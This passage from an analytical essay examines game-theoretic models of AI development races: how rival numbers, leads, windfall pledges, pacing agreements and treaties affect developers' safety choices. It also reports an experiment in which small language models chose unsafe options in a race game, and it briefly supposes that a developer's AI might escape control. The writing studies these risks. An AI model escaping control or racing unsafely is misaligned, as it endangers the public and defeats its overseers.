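The model also allows only the winner to cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues defend this by counting a developer that skimps on precautions and reaches a disastrous AI first as the winner. But that leaves out accidents on the way to the final system, and the runner-up can be much more reckless than the leader. As decisiveness grows in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the runner-up's safety approaches (1 − e)Δ/e, which is zero at e = 1. Its recklessness does no harm if it never builds anything dangerous. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, the race gets more dangerous, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. With more than two developers, each one that could cause a disaster would add to the risk, including those with no hope of winning.

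A single, permanent choice of safety level is a strange assumption for a race that lasts years. Armstrong and colleagues imagine developers reaching the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others, but developers who can respond to cuts can also respond to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

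If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may either race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. This is a reason to doubt that the curse of too much information applies to developers who can watch and respond to one another.

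Developers in the basic model can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real ones should try. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge, called a windfall clause, under which the winner gives a share of its profits to good causes. Since this makes losing less bad, the pledge works like a reduction in enmity. If the winner gives away half and developers regard a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies enmity by 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625. With a margin of 0.2 and e = 1 before the pledge, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32, and the risk falls from 80 to 68 percent.

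Developers also have more reason to sign the pledge when there are more of them. With µ = e = 1, and if capabilities become public only after the pledge, each developer's expected payoff without it is about 0.17 when there are two developers and only 0.03 when there are five. A pledge to give everything away would remove the reason to cut corners, so even developers that dislike the chosen causes might prefer it. But in the version that Bova and colleagues analyse, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so even a developer in twentieth place can block it.

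## Whether more rivals make each developer take more risk

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers behind the runner-up do not affect the leader's safety once everyone knows the margin, because the highest score always wins. If a developer can also win from behind, every rival affects it. Economists disagree about whether extra rivals then make each developer more or less reckless. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are usually the worst case, while Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that more firms make the race riskier. Gan's model can give either answer, depending on how much of the danger each developer takes into account.

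### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed make the firm more likely to build AGI first, while those put into safety lower the risk of doom but delay AGI's arrival.

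When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the increase comes entirely out of safety. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms expect to lose from AGI rather than gain, but race anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

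Suppose, for example, that AGI, whoever builds it, has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 10, and otherwise earns the winner 15. With two equal firms, each can expect 0.6 × 15/2 − 0.4 × 10, or 0.5. With five, each can expect 1.8 − 4, or −2.2, so all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. The same is true with any number of firms from three up. But a firm that quits still faces the risk from the others and can expect −4, so it does better by staying in.

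*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this kind of situation a "suicide region" and argues that even the threat of extinction won't make firms hold back. In the example, if the harm from a catastrophe rises from 10 to 100, the firm's expected payoff is −38.2 for staying and −40 for quitting, so it still stays. The amount of harm hardly matters to the decision because the firm faces the same 40 percent risk whether it stays or quits.

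That would change if quitting made the world even slightly safer. If one firm's exit cut the risk from 40 to 35 percent, its payoff from quitting would be −35 and it would quit, though with the original cost of 10 it would still stay. This may be why Fudenberg and Koh, who model two firms that each affect the shared danger, find that racing stops being an equilibrium when the danger is high enough. A firm can probably reduce the danger more by stopping if it is one of two than if it is one of twenty, so a large field is more likely to end up in the suicide region.

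In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers have enough for both speed and safety.

A fixed pool of resources reasonably describes an industry short of chips, where a newcomer's chips would otherwise have gone to another developer. It fits less well when the newcomer is a company like Amazon, which brings its own money and may cause more chips to be made. The industry's resources would then grow with the number of developers.

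### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In Polborn's earlier model, which has no pool to divide, each player chooses how loosely to restrain a dangerous technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger and the player more likely to win a prize, but beyond some unknown level it destroys everyone. That level is the same for all players, so the risk depends only on the loosest player's choice, which makes this a weakest-link problem.

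A player that is more careful than another lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it takes more risk until it matches the least careful player. Everyone ends up equally reckless, even if some care much less about winning.

How reckless the developers are depends on the one that most wants to win. Let v be the value of the prize to that developer divided by its stake, which is what it would lose in a catastrophe apart from its chance of the prize. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk igniting the oceans with an atomic bomb. Someone who meant that literally would have v = 0. Someone with v = 1 would be indifferent between losing without a catastrophe and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe.

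Suppose all n players are equally loose and the most eager one loosens its restraint by another 1 percent. Its chance of winning rises by about

α(n − 1)/n²

percentage points, where α measures how strongly the contest favours better technology. The factor (n − 1)/n² is the player's chance of winning, 1/n, times its chance of losing. It equals 0.25 with two players, 0.22 with three, 0.16 with five and 0.05 with twenty. A small improvement matters most in an even match between two players, since one of twenty will probably lose with or without it.

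The extra 1 percent also lowers everyone's chance of survival by ε percent. If the stake is worth 1, the player risks losing 1 + v/n, which is the stake plus its expected share of the prize. It has no reason to loosen further if

((n − 1)/n²) × αv/(1 + v/n) ≤ ε.

Adding players lowers (n − 1)/n², which reduces the benefit of loosening. It also lowers v/n, which makes survival worth less, so players lose less by being reckless. When v is below 1, the first effect is always larger, and two players are the worst case.

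A player that causes a catastrophe loses its whole stake no matter how many others lose theirs, because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". With pollution, by contrast, each polluter suffers a smaller share of the harm it causes when there are more polluters.

In Polborn's worked example, the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. If we set α to 1, so that the chance of winning is also proportional to looseness, the safest equilibrium has these risks:

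| Players (n) | Prize worth a tenth of the stake | Prize worth three times the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 11% |

In this model, a single developer would take no risk because it has nobody to beat. Adding a second developer therefore always increases risk, even when going from two developers to twenty reduces it.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the encouraging result for twenty players. The table shows the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which every player takes as much risk as possible, because once one player does so, the others gain nothing by holding back. Polborn cites an argument that players will naturally coordinate on the safest equilibrium, and notes that they would reach it if they moved in turn. This seems more plausible for two developers than for twenty.

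The comparison also assumes that newcomers are no more eager than the existing players. If two players each value the prize at a tenth of the stake, and a third joins who values it at half, the risk rises from 2.3 percent to 8.7 percent because the original players match the newcomer. A larger field is more likely to include a player that eager.

Finally, the condition above only ensures that no player gains from a small change, and a player with little chance of winning may still gain from a large one. This possibility matters when α is high. With v at 0.1 and α at 30, Polborn's formula puts the risk at 42 percent for two players and 12 percent for twenty. But at 12 percent, one of the twenty could loosen its restraint by a tenth and raise its chance of winning from 5 to 48 percent, which is well worth the extra risk. Once we rule out large changes too, the safest equilibrium for twenty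 players has a risk of about 31 percent, so more players still reduce the risk, but much less than the formula implies.

### How much of the danger each developer counts

In Gan's model, developers choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, which reduces the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might strike. In the baseline, one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the whole period by more when development is faster, so a developer in a hurry could reduce it a lot by waiting a month.

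A developer speeds up until V reaches a certain hurdle. To find the hurdle, suppose one of n equal developers finishes a month earlier. It gains in two ways:

- Its rewards come a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
- It has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, which is worth κ(n − 1)π/n. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves its odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

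Against this, the industry's hazard rises. Gan's baseline assumes that each developer accounts for one nth of that hazard, so one developer's extra speed adds V/n. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by n gives the hurdle:

V = nr + κ(n − 1)π.

If a common rule slowed all the developers together, no developer's chance of winning the prize would change and the rule would account for all of the hazard, so the hurdle would be just r.

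Gan uses an r of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075, and a prize worth three times what each developer would keep without it. With these values, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four, and the chance of catastrophe is 53, 75 and 81 percent respectively. Gan chose κ to make three developers race at an assumed speed, so comparing the results for different numbers of developers is more informative than any single result.

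The number of developers would matter even without a prize. The hurdle would then be nr, which is 0.75 percent for three developers and 5 percent for twenty. Twenty developers without a prize would race as hard as two developers with a prize, because each of the twenty would ignore nineteen twentieths of the danger.

That depends on the assumption that the industry's total hazard, at a given speed, stays the same however many developers there are, so each new developer makes everyone else's AI less dangerous. This might be right if only the first very powerful system could cause a catastrophe, because any given developer is less likely to build it when there are twenty developers than when there are three. But if any developer's AI could escape control, twenty developers would be more dangerous than three at the same speed.

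Gan therefore also tries a version in which each developer's hazard is fixed at the level it has when there are three. A developer's private gain from a month is the same as before, but we now multiply it by 3 for any number of developers, instead of by n. The hurdle becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/n)π.

Since π falls as the prize is set against more developers' stakes, this hurdle rises and then falls:

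| Developers (n) | Hurdle, industry hazard fixed | Chance of catastrophe, industry hazard fixed | Hurdle, hazard per developer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 81% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 23.6% | 81% | 3.5% |

Gan's calculations go up to five developers, and the row for twenty follows from the formulas. With four or more developers, each already puts as much computing power as it can into research. Another rival therefore can't make them take more risk, and the chance of catastrophe stops rising at 81 percent.

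With a fixed hazard per developer, each of five developers has slightly less reason to hurry than each of three, but the total risk is still higher with five. To bring it down to the level with three, each of the five would have to cut its own hazard by 40 percent. In the baseline, that cut requires a hurdle of roughly 5 percent a month, but the hurdle with five developers is still 7.5 percent.

Each of twenty developers would be much more cautious, with a hurdle of 3.5 percent. But Gan reports a combined risk of 33 percent for three developers at a hurdle of 2.75 percent. If each of the twenty were at least as hazardous as each of those three, their combined risk would be above 90 percent. So each additional rival can make the world more dangerous even if it doesn't make individual developers more reckless.

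This doesn't happen in Polborn's model because the players' risks don't accumulate. If nineteen players have already tried a level of restraint and survived, the twentieth can safely try it too. That is plausible when the answer is the same for everyone, as with whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere. It is less plausible for AI developers who train different systems and make different mistakes, although those who copy one another's methods may share some dangers.

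### The number at which the prize matters most

Polborn's condition and Gan's version with a fixed hazard per developer turn out to contain the same expression. If v is again the prize divided by the stake, the strength of the contest depends on n through

(n − 1)/(n(n + v)).

In Gan's model the stake is the value each developer keeps if it survives without winning. The expression rises with n as long as n² − 2n is less than v, so it peaks at

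n = 1 + √(1 + v).

Risk is highest with two developers if the prize is worth less than the stake, and with exactly three if the prize is worth three times the stake. It is highest with four if the prize is worth between 5 and 11 times the stake, and with five if it is worth between 11 and 19 times. The prize would have to be worth about 360 times the stake for risk to be highest with twenty developers.

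The peak exists because an extra rival has two effects on a developer's incentive to race. It lowers the developer's expected share of the prize, so the developer has less to lose in a catastrophe. But it also makes a small gain in speed less likely to win the prize. If the prize is very valuable compared with the stake, the first effect is important and the peak occurs at a larger number of rivals.

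Nobody has measured v for real developers. Gan's figure of 3 is an assumption about company value, and a company's shareholders might accept that kind of gamble. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the decision-makers would also lose their own lives, and Polborn thinks almost anyone's v would be below 1. In that case, the worst number of developers is two. But the decision-makers may not believe that extinction is possible, and may then act as if only the company were at stake.

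### Changing the lead and the number separately

So far all the developers have been level. In Gan's contest, a developer with a lead of L months over m level rivals wins the prize with probability

e^(κL)/(e^(κL) + m).

For a 12-month lead, this gives 71 percent against one rival, 55 percent against two, 38 percent against four and 11 percent against nineteen.

Under the formula, doubling the number of rivals also cancels out about nine months of lead. A developer 12 months ahead of two rivals has the same chance of winning as one 21 months ahead of four, or 42 months ahead of nineteen. The nine-month figure depends on Gan's value for κ, and would be smaller if early arrival mattered more. In the limit where the first to arrive always wins, the figure falls to zero, and the number of rivals no longer affects the chance of winning for a leader with any lead at all.

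A developer's chance of winning is different from its incentive to speed up. The table below uses Gan's payoffs to show how much one more month of speed would raise the developer's expected payoff, counting only the prize and not the added danger.

| Rivals | Chance of winning, all level | Gain from a month, all level | Chance of winning, 12 months ahead | Gain from a month, 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
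| 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 71% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 2.5% | 55% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.3% | 38% | 2.5% |
| 19 | 5% | 0.9% | 11% | 1.7% |

A lead makes a developer more relaxed when it has one or two rivals, but more eager when it has four or nineteen. One of twenty evenly matched developers has so little chance of winning that another month hardly matters, but a year's lead gives it a chance worth competing for.

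In every case the gain is largest when the chance of winning is about one in three. Evenly matched developers have that chance when there are three of them, which is the peak found above. A developer 12 months ahead has it when there are about five rivals. Whether another rival makes the leader more reckless therefore depends on the size of the lead. Going from two rivals to four reduces the gain for a developer with no lead but increases it for one that is a year ahead.

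This result differs from that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a larger known margin always allows the leader to be safer because it only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. In Gan's contest, no lead guarantees a win, so a leader with many rivals can always improve its chances by going faster.

### Holding back alone, and publishing everything

The number of rivals also affects what happens when one developer slows down alone. In Gan's baseline, if one of three developers almost stops its research, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a common rule slowed all three to the same pace, the risk would fall to 6 percent, so the lone developer achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would. A developer that instead limits research to 5 or 10 percent of its computing power also achieves less than a third of the reduction that the same limit would bring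 if it applied to everyone.

Most of the 18-point drop is the direct effect of the one developer stopping. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, and the last few points come from their slowing down. If the industry's hazard is fixed, the direct effect is smaller in a larger field, because each developer accounts for a third of the hazard when there are three and a twentieth when there are twenty.

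The number of developers can also affect whether rivals respond to one developer's restraint by slowing down or speeding up. When n developers are level, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times the stake. This is always true with two developers. The prize must be worth more than 3 times the stake with three developers, 15 times with five, and 360 times with twenty.

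The peak formula gives three, five and twenty at these same values. When one developer holds back, every other developer's chance of winning rises. Those whose chances were already high can ease off, but those who were unlikely to win now have more reason to try, as is the case for each of five evenly matched developers when the prize is worth three times the stake.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments to go slowly. In their model, a company that can convincingly promise a slower and safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. Gan's condition suggests this is more likely with two or three developers than with twenty.

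Gan also describes a case in which the number of developers doesn't matter because every developer publishes all its capabilities findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so speed doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. When one developer does research, the industry moves forward 1/n as far as it would if all n developers did the same. Both the effect on when the rewards arrive and the added hazard are scaled by 1/n, so the fractions cancel and the hurdle is r for any n, as it is under a common rule.

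In the calibrated model, average research falls from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent. This is surprising because Bostrom argues that openness puts more developers at the frontier and makes it harder to pause. Both could be right, because full and immediate openness would put all developers level and remove any hope of a lead, while partial openness helps followers catch up but still leaves a lead to win.

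In practice, developers don't publish all their research immediately. A developer that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private can race on that part. Gan's model also leaves out foreign developers, who could read the findings without publishing their own. The more developers there are, the more likely at least one will withhold some research.

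### What people and language models do in a race

Two recent experiments used versions of a game from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, which any number of teams can play. Teams either follow safety precautions or skip them and work s times as fast, and they tend to copy whoever does better. A team that always skips precautions has a chance p of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the race is short and the final prize dwarfs all other income, teams as a group do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only if p is above

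1 − 1/(nHs), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

Between the two values, most teams skip precautions even though everyone would be better off if all teams took them. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this range runs from 33 to 78 percent with two teams. The upper end rises to 88 percent with three teams, 94 percent with five and 99 percent with twenty. A larger group is more likely to include at least one team that skips precautions, and that team wins.

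Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of this game, the repeated race described earlier. If both players are safe in a round, each earns 1 point, and if both are unsafe, each earns 2. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.

The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points but may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair's group. The loser faces no such risk and keeps what it earned during the rounds.

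The results supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People acted unsafely about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The clearest pattern was retaliation, or perhaps imitation. A player's odds of being unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). After a round in which both had been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of being unsafe by about a quarter.

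The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out what the player did in the first round. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, so that being ahead makes another unsafe choice a little more likely. The researchers found all this after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on these results.

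Every race had two players, so the experiment examines the lead, not the number of rivals. It does suggest one way the number could matter. If people respond to an unsafe move by anyone, a larger field gives them more unsafe moves to respond to.

*Humans Are More Diverse* comes closer to testing the number directly, with language models as the players. Two small OpenAI models each played against copies of themselves in races of three, four and five, making 6,120 decisions in 180 races. The share of unsafe choices was:

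| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models made unsafe choices most often with four players, but GPT-5.4-nano's rates varied so little with the number of players that its peak may be due to chance. The choice of model and the instructions each had a far larger effect than the number of players. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

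The payoffs also changed with the number of players. Players split 4 points each round regardless of group size, and each player who is safe loses 1 point. If everyone is safe, each earns 0.33 points with three players, nothing with four and −0.2 with five. A model that became less safe in a larger group might have been reacting to the lower income, not to the extra rivals. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and no matching two-player races.

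It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. Results from small models are also weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would play, and even weaker evidence of how companies would.

Without personality instructions, GPT-5-nano responded to falling behind somewhat as people do, acting unsafely 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when in last place. When instructed to take risks, it acted unsafely more often when leading (63 percent) than when in last place (50 percent). This may be because unsafe players move faster and so tend to lead.

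Experiments have therefore not settled which model is right. A better experiment would vary only the number of players, keep the payoffs and the leader's margin fixed, and include a catastrophe that hits everyone.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

The models differ mainly in whether a new developer brings its own resources or takes a share of everyone else's, and in whether it adds a separate danger or shares in an existing one. The table lists what happens in each model as rivals join a race that already has two developers.

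| Assumption | Model | Risk-taking by each developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers divide a fixed pool of resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rises | Rises |
| The loosest developer sets the danger, and the prize is worth less than the stake | Polborn | Falls | Falls |
| The loosest developer sets the danger, and the prize is worth three times the stake | Polborn | Rises up to three developers, then falls | Rises up to three developers, then falls |
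| The loosest developer sets the danger, and a newcomer is much more eager to win | Polborn | Rises | Rises |
| Developers divide a fixed total hazard | Gan | Rises until all are at full speed | Rises until all are at full speed |
| Each developer adds its own hazard, and the prize is worth three times the stake | Gan | Rises up to three developers, then falls | Rises |
| All developers publish everything at once | Gan | No effect | No effect |
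| Unsafe teams outrun safe ones, and the prize dwarfs other income | Han and colleagues | Rises | Rises |

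## Keeping a pacing agreement among three, five or twenty developers

In most of the models so far, developers would do better if they all slowed down together. But under a pacing agreement, each developer could do even better by racing while the others keep to the agreement, so it has to give everyone a reason not to cheat. Economists know this problem from price cartels. Every firm in a cartel profits when all keep prices high, but any one firm profits more by undercutting the rest.

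### How much the future must matter

Suppose n equal developers share a prize worth 1 in every round of a repeated game. While they all keep to the agreement, each gets 1/n per round. A developer that cheats takes the whole prize in that round, but the agreement collapses and everyone gets nothing after that.

Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a payment in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same payment now. Keeping the agreement is then worth

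(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ)),

and cheating is worth 1. A developer keeps its word if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The weight on the future must therefore be at least 0.67 with three developers, 0.80 with five and 0.95 with twenty. A cheater always takes the whole prize, but an honest developer's share shrinks as n grows, so the future must count for more to make honesty worthwhile.

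If developers discount the future only because the race might end, δ is the chance of another round, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). The condition is then that the race must last at least n rounds on average. If the others need three months to discover cheating, a round is three months long. The race must then last nine months on average for three developers to keep the agreement, fifteen months for five, and five years for twenty. Monthly inspections would shorten these times to three, five and twenty months.

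Inequality makes the condition stricter. A developer with a share s of the prize needs δ to be at least 1 − s, so the developer with the smallest share is the hardest to satisfy. If five developers expect 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the prize, the last one needs δ = 0.95, as each of twenty equal developers does. A big lead can therefore make an agreement harder to keep even when n stays the same, unless the leader gives some of its share to the others. (A developer that is far behind may not be able to take the whole prize by cheating, which makes it less of a problem.)

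Checking compliance also takes more work as the number of developers grows. If every developer has to watch every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three developers, 10 for five and 190 for twenty. A shared inspector avoids most of this work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Outside evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company and verify that it keeps its commitments. Twenty developers would then need 20 teams of evaluators instead of 190 pairwise checks, provided they all trusted the evaluators.

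### Where AI differs from a cartel

Cartel members can punish a cheat in later months because they keep selling to the same customers, but a race to the first very powerful AI may have only one prize. If a cheat can win it before anyone notices, nobody can punish the cheat afterwards, and it makes no difference how much developers care about later rounds. Suppose a cheat needs six months of secret work to get safely ahead. If the others find out after two months, they have four months to respond. If they find out after seven, the agreement fails whether there are two developers or twenty.

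Cheating may also go unseen. Developers can't look inside one another's unreleased models, and a rival's sudden success might come from luck. If the others notice cheating with probability q in each round, a developer that cheats until someone notices can expect 1/(1 − δ(1 − q)), and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + q).

If a breach has an even chance of being noticed, the race must last 5 rounds on average for the agreement to hold among three developers, 9 among five and 39 among twenty. The same lengths are needed if detection is certain but the punishment is mild, so that developers who go back to racing still share half the prize. The mild-punishment case may be closer to reality, since leading developers have been racing for years and some have grown very rich.

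Honest developers can come under suspicion too. If each has a 2 percent chance per round of looking like a cheat, at least one will look guilty in 6 percent of rounds with three developers, 10 percent with five and 33 percent with twenty. An agreement that ended at the first false alarm would last about 17 rounds with three developers and 3 with twenty. More forgiving developers could keep it going longer, but would also make cheating more tempting.

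Cooperation is easier for AI developers than for a cartel in one respect. A firm that undercuts a cartel by a penny can take the whole market, but a developer that gets slightly ahead may still lose. The table therefore includes how much weight developers must put on the future to keep the agreement if cheating brings only a better chance of winning, instead of the whole prize. That chance is what a year's head start gives in Gan's contest, which is 55 percent with three developers, 38 percent with five and 11 percent with twenty.

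| Developers (n) | Cheat takes all, certain detection | Cheat takes all, even chance of detection | Cheat gains a year's head start, certain detection | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 190 |

In the fourth column, going from three developers to twenty matters much less. The standard model gives large groups poor odds of keeping an agreement in large part because it assumes that a developer who cheats takes everything.

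### Experiments with two to eight firms

Economists have tested the effect of group size by paying people to act as competing firms. A player who keeps prices high or output low is in much the same position as a developer who goes slowly, because restraint helps the group but puts the individual at a disadvantage.

In *Price Competition and Market Concentration* (2000), Dufwenberg and Gneezy put players in groups of two, three or four. Each player chose a whole number from 2 to 100. The player with the lowest number won that many points, the others got nothing, and tied players split the points. If both players in a pair choose 100, they get 50 each, but either could get 99 by choosing 99 instead. The same reasoning applies at 99, and so on downwards, so game theory predicts that players will choose numbers at or near 2 whatever the group size.

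The players changed groups at random after each of ten rounds, so nobody could build a lasting agreement or punish a particular rival. After some rounds of learning, groups of three and four came close to the prediction, while pairs stayed well above it. The repeated-game condition can't explain this difference. A simpler explanation is that one low number spoils the result for everybody. If each player has a 70 percent chance of choosing a high number, everyone does so in 49 percent of pairs, 34 percent of groups of three, 17 percent of groups of five and less than 0.1 percent of groups of twenty.

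In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had fixed groups of two to five participants choose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The price fell in a straight line as total output rose. In such a market, firms that don't cooperate still earn 4n/(n + 1)² of the highest possible joint profit, which is 89 percent for two firms, 75 percent for three, 64 percent for four and 56 percent for five. Pairs sometimes held output below the level predicted without cooperation. Groups of three produced about the predicted amount, and groups of four and five produced that much or more. The larger groups therefore cooperated less, even though they had more to gain from it.

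Neither experiment let players talk. Fonseca and Normann's *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012) compared groups of two, four, six and eight that set prices with and without written chat. Talking raised profits at every size, most of all in medium-sized groups. Pairs already colluded fairly well without talking, and the largest groups had trouble even when they could talk. Groups that had been able to chat kept colluding after the experimenters switched the chat off.

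This is encouraging for a field of about five developers, whose leaders can and do talk, although antitrust law may limit what they can agree to. It is less encouraging for twenty, because none of the three experiments tested a group that large. The experiments are decent evidence that four players find it much harder than two to cooperate without talking. They are only weak evidence about trillion-dollar companies, because they had small stakes, clear rules and no final prize that would end the game.

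### Why treaties tend to stay small

Developers or states can also stay out of an agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett studied treaties that are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such treaties may attract many members when cooperation would bring little benefit, but tend to stay small when it would bring a lot.

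One version of the argument, in which each developer chooses how much to slow down, fits pacing quite well. Each unit of slowing gives every developer, including the one that slows, a benefit of 1, while slowing by q units imposes a loss of q²/2 on the developer that slows. A developer acting alone slows by 1 unit, because slowing further would add more to its loss than to its benefit. The k members of a treaty count the benefits to one another, so each slows by k units.

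A member of a four-member treaty will leave, because it gets n + 4 by staying and n + 5.5 by leaving. The remaining three still slow by 3 units each, while the one that left slows by only 1. In a treaty of three, a member gets n + 1.5 whether it stays or leaves, so a treaty of three can hold, but no larger one can, however many developers there are.

| Developers (n) | Payoff without a treaty | Payoff for each of three members | Payoff for each outsider | Payoff if all joined | Share of the possible gain achieved |
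|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | – | 4.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 45% |
| 20 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 25.5 | 200 | 3% |

If all twenty developers joined, everyone would be about ten times better off, but the stable treaty achieves almost none of that gain. Outsiders also do better than members, so each developer would rather leave signing to others.

The limit of three depends on the exact costs and benefits. Members could try to hold a larger group together by threatening to race if anyone leaves, but racing would hurt them too, so after a departure they would be tempted to forgive the leaver and keep the agreement going without it. When Barrett allows only threats that members would still want to carry out after someone leaves, large treaties again hold only if there is little to gain from them.

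AI may be a harder case than this example, because an outsider might win the race as well as enjoy the extra safety. But treaties can change the payoffs. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, partly because its members restricted trade in those chemicals with outsiders.

### When a few are enough

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is a classic source for the view that large groups cooperate badly, but it also describes an exception. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the collective good that it would provide the good alone.

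A developer could be in this position if it feared catastrophe enough. Suppose three equal developers face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's baseline, and each accounts for a third of the hazard. If one stops completely and the others don't react, the risk falls to about 60 percent. The developer that stops gives up its one-in-three chance of the prize but is more likely to keep its stake, which is what it would have without the prize. Stopping is the better choice if the prize is worth less than about 1.8 times the stake.

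With five developers and the same total risk, a developer will stop alone only if the prize is worth less than 1.6 times the stake. With twenty, the prize must be worth less than 1.4 times the stake. The number of developers makes little difference because one developer among twenty can reduce the danger only slightly by stopping, but also gives up only a small chance of winning. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth three times the stake, so nobody would stop alone.

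Thomas Schelling, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), asked how many people must cooperate for the cooperators to be better off than if nobody did. Suppose that a developer loses 1 by slowing down, and that each developer gains 2 in safety if everyone slows down, with each contributing equally. Those who slow down are then better off, even if the rest race, as long as they make up more than half of the developers, which means at least 2 out of 3, 3 out of 5 or 11 out of 20.

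The outsiders still do better than the members, and in a real race they may overtake them. A partial agreement can therefore last only about as long as the gap between its members and the best outsider. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot was 93 days behind Anthropic on 3 December 2026. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped improving their AI that day, they would have had about three months before Moonshot reached Anthropic's level. Adding Amazon and Meta would not have given them longer, because the time available depends mostly on the closest developer outside the group.

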